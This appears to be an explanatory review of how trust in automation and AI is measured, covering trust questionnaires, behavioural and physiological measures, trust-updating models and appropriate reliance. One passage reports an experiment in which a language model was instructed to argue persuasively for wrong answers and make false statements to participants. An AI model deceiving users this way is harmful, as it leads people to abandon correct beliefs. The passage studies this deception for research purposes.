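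Wright and colleagues, working with the US Army Research Laboratory, analysed 503 completed questionnaires from 91 people who had worked with an autonomous agent to find targets in a simulated environment across six experiments. Two factors accounted for over 71 percent of the variance in the answers, and the result held when the researchers kept only one questionnaire per person. They had also discarded questionnaires with "contradictory" answers, in which someone gave the same rating to most of the trust items and most of the distrust items. A person who both trusts and distrusts a machine would be likely to answer this way, so discarding these questionnaires should have favoured a single factor over two.

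Item 12, "I am familiar with the system", fitted poorly: the factors explained less than half of its variance. This is not surprising, since people can be very familiar with a machine they consider useless.

Scharowski and colleagues ran the largest test, and registered their hypotheses and methods in advance. They showed 1,485 US residents two short videos each, one of an automated car and one of a chatbot. In one of the two videos the AI behaved well, and in the other it failed. The failing car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing, and the failing chatbot stated that 50 is bigger than 5,000. Participants filled in the Jian questionnaire after each video, with "AI" in place of "system". The researchers then compared a model that had one factor with a model that had two:

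| Measure of fit | Conventional standard | One factor | Two factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSEA (error, adjusted for the model's complexity) | below 0.06 | 0.157 | 0.103 |
| SRMR (typical gap between predicted and actual correlations) | 0.08 or less | 0.085 | 0.051 |
| CFI (improvement over a model with unrelated items) | 0.95 or more | 0.887 | 0.952 |

The one-factor model fails every test of fit. The two-factor model fits much better but still misses the RMSEA standard by a wide margin, so it may not be the right model either. Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, also found separate trust and distrust factors in the Jian questionnaire, using a method that accounts for repeated answers from the same person.

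The second factor could come from the wording, because all five distrust items are negative statements and some people habitually agree or disagree with negative statements, whatever the subject. Scharowski and colleagues have some evidence against this, because they also asked participants how they felt while watching. Positive feelings had a moderate correlation with trust but only a weak negative one with distrust. If distrust were just the opposite of trust, the two correlations should have been about the same size. The evidence isn't decisive, because the feelings came from a questionnaire too. But researchers lose nothing by calculating separate scores for trust and distrust, as Scharowski and colleagues recommend, and they avoid confusing the newcomer with the veteran.

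### Whether the scores mean anything

A questionnaire may produce consistent answers but still measure the wrong thing. It has *validity* if it measures what its makers intended, and researchers can check this in several ways.

One way to test a trust questionnaire is to see whether its scores differ between machines that deserve different amounts of trust. In Scharowski and colleagues' experiment, the average trust score was 4.10 for the safe car and 2.06 for the dangerous one, and 4.57 for the accurate chatbot and 2.00 for the inaccurate one. Whether the AI behaved well explained 45 percent of the variance in trust scores. McGrath and colleagues found similarly large effects when they gave people written descriptions of a self-driving car, a virtual assistant and a medical app that performed well or badly. These are easy tests, since almost any questionnaire would register the difference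 between a car that stops for pedestrians and one that doesn't. They don't show whether scores would differ between a grid adviser that is right 90 percent of the time and one that is right 95 percent of the time.

Another weakness of the chatbot videos is that participants saw little risk in the accurate chatbot, rating it 8 out of 100. If trust requires some risk, as it does under most definitions, their trust scores for that chatbot may measure something closer to a good opinion.

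Trust scores can also be checked against related measures. McGrath and colleagues found that people who generally trust machines gave higher scores, while a general tendency to trust other people made little difference in most of their comparisons. Statistical models that included trust scores explained more than 70 percent of the variance in whether participants said they would use each system. However, participants reported their trust and their intentions in the same sitting, about an imaginary situation, and did not use the systems.

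Questionnaires can also be biased. In 2019, Robert Gutzwiller and colleagues reported evidence that the Jian questionnaire makes people appear more trusting than they are. If the bias were equal in every score, it would have little effect on a comparison between two machines, but it could mislead a company that takes any average above the midpoint of 4 as proof that its operators trust a machine.

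Researchers also often alter the questionnaire items they borrow. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications do this, for example by replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence". *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), which covers studies that use the Jian questionnaire, cautions that such changes can easily invalidate a previously validated measure.

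The twelve-item questionnaire is too long for an operator to complete in the middle of a task, so McGrath and colleagues made a three-item version and tested it in two further studies. It detected differences in trustworthiness and predicted intentions much as the full questionnaire did. The shorter version makes it practical to question the same person many times and track changes in their trust. However, three items are too few to give dependable separate scores for trust and distrust.

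### Whether different questionnaires measure the same trust

Yamani and colleagues compared the Jian questionnaire with one by Eric Chancey and colleagues, whose items follow Lee and See's division into performance, process and purpose. They pooled data from earlier experiments and found that scores on the two were only weakly related, so someone with a high trust score on one could easily have an average score on the other. Two laboratories using different questionnaires could therefore disagree about whether a new display increases trust, even if neither made a mistake.

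Razin and Feigh reach a more hopeful conclusion from a much broader comparison. They matched up the factors in the better-tested questionnaires, then turned to experiments that had used questionnaires with several factors. Researchers who run such experiments often report a *regression*, an equation that estimates how strongly one factor predicts another. For example, one regression might show that people who consider a machine competent also trust it more, and another that people who trust it more intend to use it. Razin and Feigh combined these results in a *meta-analysis*, a statistical summary of many studies, to find which connections appear consistently.

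Razin and Feigh conclude that the questionnaires converge on one structure, in which several beliefs about a machine influence each other and contribute to an intention to trust it. Some questionnaires mainly cover beliefs about how well the machine performs, and others cover beliefs about the person's relationship with it. Razin and Feigh suggest that a person may turn such beliefs, which vary by degree, into a yes-or-no decision once the beliefs pass some threshold, but they leave the mechanism to later work.

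The weak relationship that Yamani and colleagues found does not refute this, since two questionnaires could measure different facets of one structure, but it does mean that researchers cannot use them interchangeably. The meta-analysis is also limited because its regressions connect answers to some questions with answers to others, usually from the same person on the same day. They can show how people's stated beliefs relate to each other, but not that those beliefs guide what people do.

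### What the numbers on a trust scale can support

A percentage change in a trust score is not a percentage change in trust, because it depends on how the answers are numbered, which is arbitrary. If an operator's score rises from 2.5 to 3.5 after a software update, with answers numbered from 1 to 7, the increase is 40 percent. With the same answers numbered from 0 to 6, the score rises from 1.5 to 2.5, an increase of 67 percent. In the experiment by Scharowski and colleagues, the safe car's trust score was about twice the dangerous car's, but it would be about three times as high if the numbering started at 0.

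The *level of measurement* determines which comparisons between numbers are meaningful. On an *ordinal* scale, only the order matters, as with first, second and third place in a race. On an *interval* scale, equal steps also represent equal differences. On a *ratio* scale, zero also means none of the quantity, so something can be twice as long or 40 percent heavier. Temperature in degrees Celsius is interval but not ratio. A day at 14 °C is not 40 percent hotter than a day at 10 °C, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit, about 57 and 50, differ by only about 14 percent.

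In 2020, Wei, Bolton and Humphrey concluded that trust in automation has an ordinal level of measurement, that researchers can usually treat it as interval, and that it is unlikely to be ratio. A claim of "40 percent more trust" therefore has no clear meaning.

Whether trust ratings form an interval scale matters even for a simple average. Suppose two operators rate two systems on a seven-point scale. Both give system A a 4, while system B gets a 1 and a 6, so A has the higher average, 4 against 3.5. If only the order of the answers is meaningful, the 6 could just as well be labelled 10 and the 7 labelled 11. B would then average 5.5 and come out ahead. Treating trust as interval rules out such relabelling, so comparing averages is reasonable for most purposes, though less secure when the averages are close.

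The lack of a true zero also complicates calibration. Engineers can measure that an adviser is right 80 percent of the time, but an operator who moves a trust slider 80 percent of the way along has not necessarily matched that figure, because slider positions have no defined relation to success rates. Researchers can test whether trust rises with reliability. To judge whether an operator trusts the adviser exactly as much as it deserves, they would need a question in the same units as reliability, such as how many of the next 100 recommendations the operator expects to be right.

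### Measuring what people do

Observers can measure behaviour in natural units, such as minutes of use or numbers of accepted recommendations, without interrupting anyone. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) lists several behaviours that an earlier review had recommended for research on military aviation: whether people follow the machine's recommendations, whether they hand it tasks they could do themselves, whether they override it, whether they leave it alone even when it makes mistakes, and how quickly they act on its alerts.

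Counting how often people's final answers agree with an AI's advice can overstate how often they follow it, because they might have given the same answers alone. Suppose a radiologist and an AI would independently agree on 80 of 100 scans, and the radiologist adopts the AI's answer on 5 of the other 20. Final agreement is 85 percent, but the radiologist followed the advice in only a quarter of the cases where it could have made a difference. Researchers can measure how often advice changes people's answers by recording an answer before they show the advice and another afterwards. However, this changes the task, since a hurried radiologist might not otherwise have formed an opinion first.

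*The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) follows a convention that separates two responses to alarms. People *comply* when they act on an alarm and *rely*, in a narrower sense than usual, when they accept silence as a sign that all is well. False alarms mainly reduce compliance, as when nurses become slow to respond to a monitor that beeps all night. Missed dangers mainly reduce reliance. A single figure for "use of the alarm" would not show which of these problems a system has.

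Some researchers track people's eye movements because they expect people who trust a machine to check it less. Patton, then a doctoral student in psychology at Colorado State University, reviewed the evidence and found an average correlation of −0.31 between stated trust and looking at the automation. The negative correlation fits that expectation, but the average comes from only three correlations, in studies of 35 and six people. When Patton included an experiment in which people had to request extra information instead of glancing at it, the average weakened to −0.14.

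People also look away from a machine because they are busy. In one experiment that Patton describes, a heavier task load made people look less at the automated task while their trust stayed the same. In another, people looked less as their workload rose and also trusted the automation less, whereas the theory predicts that people look less when they trust more. Eye-tracking data from a busy control room could therefore be misread as showing growing trust when the operators are overwhelmed.

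### Estimating trust from bodily signals

Body sensors record continuously and, unlike questionnaires, do not depend on people's ability to describe their own state of mind. *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures* (Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues, 2025) is one of the more ambitious attempts to measure trust this way. Seven men and five women supervised a simulated system that examined satellite data for signs of troop movements. They could accept each of its classifications or open a page of evidence and judge for themselves. They also chose where the satellites would take photographs next.

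Each participant came to the laboratory on four days and worked with what the researchers described as a different system each time. The system was right in either 67 or 84 percent of cases, and it explained its confidence in either terse or natural language. Every 45 seconds the task paused and the participant moved a slider to show how much they agreed with the statement "I trust this autonomous system". This produced 2,304 ratings.

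Meanwhile, sensors recorded heart activity, breathing, sweat on the skin, eye movements, and the brain's electrical activity and blood oxygen. From these and other data, the researchers calculated 680 possible predictors for each 45-second period. A selection procedure kept the useful ones, about 320 on average, and a linear equation combined them to estimate the slider rating. The researchers fitted the equation on five of the six trials from each session and tested it on the sixth. They repeated this ten times with different random choices.

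On held-out trials, the equation explained an average of 64 percent of the variance in the ratings, with a typical error of about 0.13 on a 0-to-1 slider. It often followed rises and falls within a single trial, which a questionnaire at the end would not have recorded.

The result was based only partly on physiological signals. The predictors also included participants' answers to personality questionnaires, their demographic details and measures drawn from their button clicks, such as how often they agreed with the system. One candidate predictor was participants' own rating, after each trial, of how much they had relied on the system's recommendations. The selection procedure kept 69 percent of the predictors from the task and 56 percent of those about people's backgrounds, but only 28 percent of those from electrical activity in the brain.

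The test was also fairly easy, because the equation had already been fitted to data from the same person on the same day. Some participants gave consistently high or low ratings, so an equation that could identify them from their background would predict their ratings quite well without tracking their trust from moment to moment. Rindfuss and colleagues did not test the equation on new people, but they name this as the next step. In one of the tests, the error for individual participants ranged from 0.07 to 0.21.

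Bodily signals are also hard to interpret. Ranes and colleagues left them out of their measures of trust because they considered them signs of arousal, which fit stress better than trust. An operator's heart may race because they doubt the machine, or because they trust it completely but are worried about the weather. Researchers usually resolve this ambiguity by training their equations on people's own ratings of trust, as Rindfuss and colleagues did. Even a perfect equation would then reproduce those ratings, including any bias in them, though it could do so faster and without interrupting the operator.

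### The gap between stated trust and use

People's scores on trust questionnaires are only weakly related to how much they use automation, which suggests that questionnaires and behaviour do not both measure trust well. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that had measured both stated trust and use, and found that the correlation across people was on average "quite low". Patton's dissertation, which reviews the same question, reports an average correlation of 0.15. Squaring that figure shows that differences in stated trust explained about 2 percent of the variance in use.

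A correlation of 0.15 between trust and use predicts one person's behaviour barely better than chance. If both follow a bell curve, someone with above-average trust has about a 55 percent chance of using the system more than average.

The correlations behind the average range from −0.23 to 0.71. The highest comes from Muir and Moray's pasteurisation experiments, but it is based on only six people, and another correlation from the same six was −0.16. The largest sample in Patton's table, 360 people, gave 0.30 for one automated system and 0.09 for a more highly automated one. Patton also notes that one study gave a figure for a significant correlation but not for a non-significant one, which may have raised the average slightly.

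These correlations compare one person with another. The link between trust and use is stronger when the machine itself gets better or worse. Patton and Wickens also looked at experiments that varied how reliable the automation was. Greater reliability raised both trust and use, but it raised trust ratings twice as fast. Trust has no natural unit, so that ratio depends on how ratings and use are put on a common scale. Trust may also change more than use when a machine fails. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, reviewed six studies of AI advice and found that reliance did not consistently fall as much as stated trust did. Only one of the six had deliberately exposed people to AI errors, so this evidence is tentative.

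At the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, Ranes and colleagues looked for the gap among professionals. Seventeen Army aviators, averaging nearly 2,200 flight hours, each completed four five-minute trials on a flight-related simulator, where they had to monitor systems, handle communications, track a target and manage resources at the same time. They could switch on automation for any task whenever they liked, which the researchers called *delegation*. If their performance dropped too low, a prompt offered them automation, and accepting it counted as *compliance*. *Reliance* was how long the automation stayed on. The automation was 70 percent reliable in half of the trials and 90 percent reliable in the others.

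The aviators filled in a questionnaire about their general trust in technology beforehand and the Jian questionnaire after each trial. Those who trusted technology more in general gave the automation higher scores (a coefficient of 1.38, *p* = 0.047), but neither questionnaire predicted delegation, compliance or reliance. Delegation did depend on the task. The aviators delegated resource management in 59 of 68 trials and tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. They were also more likely to accept a prompt when their workload was high, with an average workload rating of 20.8 when they accepted one and 15.9 when they did not.

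Ranes and colleagues conclude that trust questionnaires are poor predictors of use. Their data are consistent with that but cannot establish it. With 17 people, a simple correlation must be about 0.48 or more to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship and had little chance of detecting one as small as 0.15. The report gives significance values for the links between trust and use but not their size, so readers cannot tell whether the links were close to zero or just imprecisely estimated.

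The researchers also found that delegation had a stronger effect on reliance than compliance did, with coefficients of 0.309 and 0.193. They take this as a sign that aviators stick with automation more when they have chosen it themselves. But delegation and compliance are the two ways to switch the automation on, so both are bound to increase the time it is on. The difference between them may instead come from timing, because a prompt appeared only after performance had dropped, and automation that started with a prompt may have had less time left to run.

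### Explaining the gap

Random measurement error, including error from poor questionnaires, is not enough to explain the weak correlation between trust and use. Such error weakens a measure's correlations with everything else. A standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. If the trust questionnaire has a reliability of 0.94 and the measure of use has a reliability of only 0.5, the correlation rises from 0.15 to 0.22, and trust still explains only about 5 percent of the differences in use.

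The questionnaires could instead be measuring the wrong thing. A score that mixes trust with distrust might hide a real connection between distrust and use. Few researchers have checked, because few report distrust separately. But in the studies by McGrath and colleagues, the Jian questionnaire predicted very well what people said they would do. Its scores are less closely related to what people actually do.

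Lee and See's distinction between trust and use allows for a low correlation between the two. Similarly, many people approve of exercise but don't do any. In some studies that Patton reviewed, statistical analysis suggested that more reliable automation leads to more use partly because it leads to more trust. So trust seems to affect use, even though it doesn't predict well which people will use a machine most.

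Besides trust, the best-supported candidate for what drives use is self-confidence. Patton's dissertation reports three experiments. In the first, people managed a simulated warehouse, and in the other two they identified hostile ships. In all three, use of the automation was related to the difference between people's trust in it and their confidence in themselves. For example, an operator who rates trust at 5 and self-confidence at 6 might work by hand, while one who rates them at 3 and 1 might use the automation. A researcher who recorded only trust would see the less trusting operator use the automation more, and so find a relationship in the wrong direction.

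Workload is plausible too. The aviators' response to prompts supports it, as does Patton's third experiment, in which perceived workload influenced how much people used the automation. But Patton found only three usable studies that had varied workload while measuring both trust and use, and their results conflicted. In one, a heavier load raised trust and made people act on more of the automation's alarms, but a lighter load made them more willing to assume all was well when no alarm sounded. In another, workload affected neither trust nor reliance.

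A real gap between people's trust and their behaviour is therefore a better explanation than bad questionnaires, and it fits well with the evidence on self-confidence. A stronger test would follow the same people over many sessions, vary workload independently of the machine's reliability, and record trust, distrust and self-confidence each time. If trust predicted a person's use well once the other factors were held steady, the low average across people would mostly reflect differences in their circumstances and skill. Until someone runs that test on a large group of professionals, an organisation that wants to know whether its operators will use a system has to watch them use it under the workload they will face.

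## How trust changes with experience and when it is well placed

A person's trust in a machine starts as an expectation and changes as the person watches the machine work. Suppose a power company installs a new grid adviser. Before using it, an operator expects it to be right most of the time. The operator follows its first recommendation, sees that the plan works, and trusts it a little more. A week later the adviser fails to account for a line that is out for maintenance, and the operator's trust drops. That drop then affects whether the operator follows the next recommendation.

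This cycle can stall if an operator switches the adviser off after its mistake, because they stop seeing its successes and so have no reason to trust it again, even if engineers have fixed the fault. It can also stall if an operator accepts every recommendation without checking, since they will miss many of the adviser's errors and may go on trusting it for too long.

People also start with different expectations. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) asked 240 US adults to estimate a simulated AI assistant's accuracy before seeing how it handled a task. Estimates were 8.4 percentage points higher for each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation.

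### Trust against self-confidence

John Lee and Neville Moray followed this cycle in two studies, published in 1992 and 1994. Volunteers ran a simulated plant that pasteurised orange juice, and could control it by hand or leave it to automatic controllers. Lee and Moray introduced faults and repeatedly asked the volunteers to rate their trust. In the 1992 study, trust fell when a fault appeared and recovered gradually. They fitted an equation in which trust depended on the plant's current performance, whether there was a fault, and what had happened in the previous trial.

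In the 1994 study, Lee and Moray also asked the volunteers how confident they were in running the plant by hand. Volunteers generally used the automation when they trusted it more than themselves and switched to manual control when they trusted themselves more, so trust in the automation alone did not explain when they took over. They also tended to stay in whichever mode they were already using.

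Patton's experiments, described above, also linked use to the difference between trust and self-confidence, and Biswas and colleagues found a similar pattern with AI. Participants chose whether to answer each question themselves or let the AI answer it. The odds of handing over a question were about 21 percent higher when a participant's estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 points higher, and about 14 percent lower when their self-confidence was 10 points higher.

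Accurate trust in the machine is therefore not enough for a good decision. Suppose an operator knows that an automated adviser is right 80 percent of the time. The operator is right 70 percent of the time but believes the figure is 90 percent. This operator will keep overruling the adviser and do worse as a result, even though their trust in it is calibrated. A more accurate view of their own skill would help them more than more information about the adviser.

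### The Beta model

Guo and Yang reduced the updating process to a short formula in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020). Their model estimates a person's trust at any moment from the machine's record of successes and failures. It keeps two running totals, *a* for good experiences and *b* for bad ones:

trust = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

Each success adds a fixed amount to *a*, and each failure adds a fixed amount to *b*. The starting totals represent what the person expected beforehand. The model takes its name from the Beta distribution, a curve that describes uncertainty about a number between 0 and 1. Its average is *a*/(*a* + *b*), and it gets narrower as the totals grow. Guo and Yang estimate the starting totals and the two fixed amounts from data on people's trust.

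In an example with invented values, an operator starts with *a* = 8 and *b* = 2, a success adds 1, and a failure adds 4.

| What the operator sees | *a* | *b* | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 8 | 2 | 0.80 |
| 10 successes | 18 | 2 | 0.90 |
| 1 failure | 18 | 6 | 0.75 |
| 36 more successes | 54 | 6 | 0.90 |

A single failure more than cancels the effect of ten successes, and the operator needs another 36 successes to get back to 0.90.

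Guo and Yang designed the model to reproduce three findings from earlier experiments: present trust depends on past trust, bad experiences usually affect trust more than good ones, and trust stabilizes as people gain experience with a machine. Trust stabilizes in the model because the totals grow, so each new success or failure changes it less. A failure at the start would have cut the operator's trust from 0.80 to 0.57, but another failure after all 46 successes and the one failure would cut it only from 0.90 to 0.84.

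When failures count four times as much as successes, trust in a machine that is right 90 percent of the time eventually settles at about 0.69, which is 0.9/(0.9 + 4 × 0.1). It settles at the machine's actual reliability only if the person gives successes and failures equal weight. Giving failures more weight may be sensible when their consequences are severe, but the resulting figure no longer estimates how often the machine is right.

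The model predicts trust ratings well in at least one setting. *Trust Calibration and Trust Respect* (2021) reports that Guo and Yang tested it on existing data from 39 people who worked with four drones in a simulated surveillance mission. The typical error was 0.072, about half the drop that a single failure caused in the example above.

However, the model updates trust only after successes and failures, and other things change trust too. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), experimenters had a robot succeed at a delivery task with 30 people and then fail. After the failure, average trust fell by 19.5 points on a 100-point scale, to 57.0. The robot then showed a sad face and apologised, and trust rose to 65.6, although the robot had not succeeded at anything in the meantime. The Beta model would have predicted no change. All 30 people received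 the apology, so there was no comparison group, and some of the recovery may have come from the passage of time.

Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) object in *A Mental Model Based Framework of Trust* that computational models usually treat trust as a matter of reliability and leave out process and purpose, the other two bases of trust that Lee and See described. A machine might get good results by a method that nobody understands, or pursue a goal that its user does not share, and the user could not detect either problem from its record of successes.

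In their alternative, a person has several possible accounts of how the machine works, gives each a probability, and trusts the machine according to the overall chance that it will do what they need. Suppose an operator thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the grid adviser checks the maintenance schedule. Its plans work 95 percent of the time if it does and 40 percent of the time if it doesn't. The overall chance is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.40, or about 79 percent. If an engineer then shows the operator that the adviser does check the schedule, the figure rises to 95 percent, even though the operator has seen no new successes. This model covers more than the Beta model but is harder to apply, because researchers have to know which accounts each person has in mind.

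### How fast people learn

Biswas and colleagues compared people's learning with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence. Their simulated assistant checked grammar, planned trips and answered questions about pictures, with its accuracy fixed at 30, 60 and 90 percent respectively. Participants did ten trials of each task. After each trial, they saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

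The benchmark was a Beta model that gives successes and failures equal weight. Before each task, participants said how they would revise their estimate if the AI's next answer were right, and how they would revise it if the answer were wrong. Their replies gave the researchers a figure *n* for how firmly each person held their initial expectation. After *t* trials, Bayes' rule requires a change of

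(outcome − current estimate) / (*n* + *t*)

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A person who starts at 70 percent with *n* = 9 should therefore lower their estimate by 7 points if the AI gets the first question wrong. Participants moved in the right direction but only about half as far as the rule requires, which in this case would be 3 or 4 points. The researchers pooled successes and failures in this analysis, so it is compatible with Guo and Yang's assumption that failures count for more.

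Participants also carried their expectations from one task to the next. If someone's estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task, it was about 3 points higher at the start of the next. Biswas and colleagues consider this irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That seems too strict, since participants used the same assistant throughout, and its performance on one task is some evidence of its general quality. But the habit could be dangerous when a system has many uses. Hospital staff who see an assistant write excellent discharge letters may trust its drug dose calculations more than they should.

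### Why average calibration is not enough

Even a person whose trust exactly matches a machine's reliability can use the machine badly. Suppose a person and an adviser consider the same 100 yes-or-no cases. The adviser is right in 80 and the person, working alone, is right in 70. If their errors are independent, then on average

- both are right in 56 cases;
- only the adviser is right in 24;
- only the person is right in 14;
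- both are wrong in 6.

They disagree in 38 cases, and the person's choice matters only in these. In the six cases where both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer, so the person has no warning. The table compares four ways to handle the disagreements.

| What the person does when they disagree | Good advice followed | Bad advice resisted | Correct answers out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never follows the adviser | 0 of 24 | 14 of 14 | 70 |
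| Always follows the adviser | 24 of 24 | 0 of 14 | 80 |
| Follows at random 80% of the time | 19.2 of 24 | 2.8 of 14 | 78 |
| Follows only when the adviser is right | 24 of 24 | 14 of 14 | 94 |

When an adviser is right 80 percent of the time, a person who follows it in a random 80 percent of disagreements seems well calibrated but gets fewer answers right than someone who always follows it. To do better than always following it, a person has to recognise which advice is bad.

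Two scores measure this ability. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* traces them to a 2023 paper by Schemmer and colleagues:

- *Relative AI reliance* covers the cases in which the person starts with a wrong answer and the advice is right. It is the share of these cases in which the person switches to the right answer.
- *Relative self-reliance* covers the cases in which the person starts with a right answer and the advice is wrong. It is the share of these cases in which the person keeps the right answer.

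In the example, the number of correct answers is 56, plus 24 times the AI-reliance score, plus 14 times the self-reliance score. A person who follows a random 80 percent of the advice scores 0.8 for AI reliance and 0.2 for self-reliance. Anyone who cannot tell good advice from bad will have scores that add up to about 1, however often they follow it, so a total well above 1 suggests that the person can tell the difference. Even someone who resists only half of the bad advice gets seven more of those cases right than someone who follows all of it, and does better overall if they reject fewer than seven of the 24 good recommendations.

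The review found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively, and ten of them took this approach. Another ten used an older method, which counts every acceptance of correct advice as appropriate. Under that method, the person in the example would get credit for 56 cases in which the advice changed nothing. But the newer scores treat all errors alike. In a cancer clinic, a missed tumour is much worse than an unnecessary biopsy, so the doctor with the most correct answers may not be the safest.

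### Whether people notice a bad adviser

People can learn to distrust an AI assistant that is always wrong, but mainly when someone tells them the right answers. Jones, Wong and colleagues found this in four experiments, reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (November 2026). Participants answered 30 difficult two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability. They then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually a language model, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers.

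The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to make false statements. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the table gives the percentage of participants who accepted its answer.

| Experiment | Participants learned the right answers? | Adviser always right before | Adviser right half the time | Adviser always wrong before |
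|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: AI, 123 students | Yes | 95 | 80 | 61 |
| 2: AI, 128 students | No | 90 | 88 | 89 |
| 3: AI | Yes | 67 | – | 21 |
| 3: AI | No | 38 | – | 48 |
| 4: AI | Yes | 90 | 55 | – |
| 4: another participant as adviser | Yes | 51 | 45 | – |

Without feedback, the adviser's record made no significant difference. The gap between 38 and 48 percent in the third experiment could easily be due to chance. The third experiment provides the best evidence, because the researchers randomly assigned its 420 students to get feedback or not, whereas they had run the first two experiments at different times. It was also the hardest test for the adviser, because the adviser always argued for the wrong answer on the final question, which was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence.

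When participants received feedback, an assistant that had been right four times out of four talked 67 percent of them out of a correct answer. On average, participants had been 95 percent sure of these answers. It was reasonable to listen, because four right answers in a row are decent evidence of a good adviser. Participants had adjusted their trust to the assistant's record, but they could not tell from it that this particular advice was bad. Average calibration has the same weakness, since trust that matches a system's overall reliability can still be misplaced in a particular case.

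Participants in the second experiment did show some suspicion. When they disagreed with the assistant in the first four conversations, they accepted its answer 83 percent of the time if the assistant was always right and 53 percent if it was always wrong. They were better at resisting false claims on these questions, where most had felt very sure of their answers. But they did not become more wary of the assistant as the conversations went on, and on the final question, where they were unsure, they accepted almost any answer it gave.

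Trust in the AI also started high. In the fourth experiment, which tested members of the public with GPT-5, people who disagreed with the AI in the first conversation accepted its answer 83 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for human advisers. After four correct answers, the AI's rate rose only to 90 percent, which was not a significant increase, so people mostly learned when to trust the AI less.

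These results probably exaggerate how easily an ordinary assistant misleads people, because the researchers chose questions that people find hard and instructed the model to be as persuasive as possible. Still, the importance of feedback fits with other evidence. In the study by Biswas and colleagues, the participants who updated in the right direction also saw the correct answer after every trial. Outside a laboratory, a doctor may wait months to find out whether a diagnosis was right, and a good system may fail too rarely for anyone to learn from its failures.

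### Explanations, uncertainty displays and disclosed limitations

If feedback is scarce, designers can instead try to show users how a system reached its answer, how certain it is or where it tends to fail, but the results so far are mostly disappointing. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reports that two common kinds of explanation, showing similar examples and highlighting the features that most influenced the AI, had no effect on appropriate reliance. Displaying the AI's uncertainty had no effect either. Measures that made people think harder worked better, such as requiring them to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, or offering them a second opinion. But 20 of the 22 studies tested novices, so the findings may not hold for experts such as radiologists or pilots.

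An explanation helps only if it looks different when the advice is wrong. If it makes all advice more convincing, people will follow more bad advice as well as more good advice. In the 100-case example, that raises the AI-reliance score and lowers the self-reliance score, and at best the person gets 80 answers right, the same as someone who always follows the advice.

Uncertainty displays are more promising in principle, because a system may be less certain when it is wrong. But the gain can be small. Suppose the adviser marks half of its wrong answers and a quarter of its right ones as doubtful in the 38 disagreements. A person who follows all its advice except the doubtful answers would get 56 + 18 + 7 = 81 cases right, only one more than by following all of it.

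*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested three ways of displaying a language model's uncertainty on 192 people, who each answered eight hard medical questions with the model's help. The model was right on four of the questions and wrong on the rest. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, another saw a score for each step of the reasoning, and a third saw uncertain words highlighted in red. A control group saw no uncertainty information.

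None of the displays improved accuracy, which ranged from 62 to 66 percent across the groups. Highlighted words made people agree with the model more often, whether it was right or wrong (73 percent of the time, against 67 percent in the control group). Scores for each step made people check less. They clicked on the model's links in 32 percent of cases, against 56 percent in the control group, and ran fewer web searches. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the scores as a substitute for checking. This would be reasonable if the scores were accurate, but language models are often overconfident when they are wrong, and the researchers deliberately kept that flaw. The experiment therefore shows the effects of typical uncertainty scores, and more accurate ones might have helped.

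Warnings about a system's limitations had a modest and inconsistent effect in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (explainable AI), a study by Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026). The researchers showed 418 people in the UK an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions, each with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the areas that had influenced the result. One group first learned that slightly rotating or blurring a photograph could greatly change the AI's assessment. This group rated individual assessments differently from a group that saw no examples beforehand, and its ratings were better calibrated on some measures of performance. The two groups' overall trust in the system did not differ after the researchers adjusted for prior attitudes.

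Participants' calibration did not improve over the 15 cases. They never learned which lesions were cancerous, so this fits with what Jones and colleagues found about feedback. Ventura and colleagues report that the set of cases a person saw explained about 31 percent of the variance in how well calibrated their case-by-case ratings were, while the introductory information explained about 3 percent. They conclude that people noticed how good the predictions were. But part of the 31 percent results from how the researchers measured calibration, which was the distance between a person's rating and the AI's performance on the cases that person saw. Even if everyone had given the same rating of 70, the distances would have varied with the AI's performance. The set of cases explained only about 6 percent of the variance in the ratings themselves, which is better evidence of how much people noticed.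 The study measured only ratings, so it cannot show whether the warning would have changed anyone's decisions.

### Whether calibration is the right goal

Benk and Sokol argue in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (October 2026) that calibrated trust may be the wrong goal for many decisions. They imagine a hiker at a fork in a foggy trail with a thunderstorm approaching. An AI tool correctly identifies the left path as the shorter one. The hiker takes that path, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and injures their head. The tool was trustworthy and the hiker trusted it, but that is little help in judging whether the hiker made a good decision.

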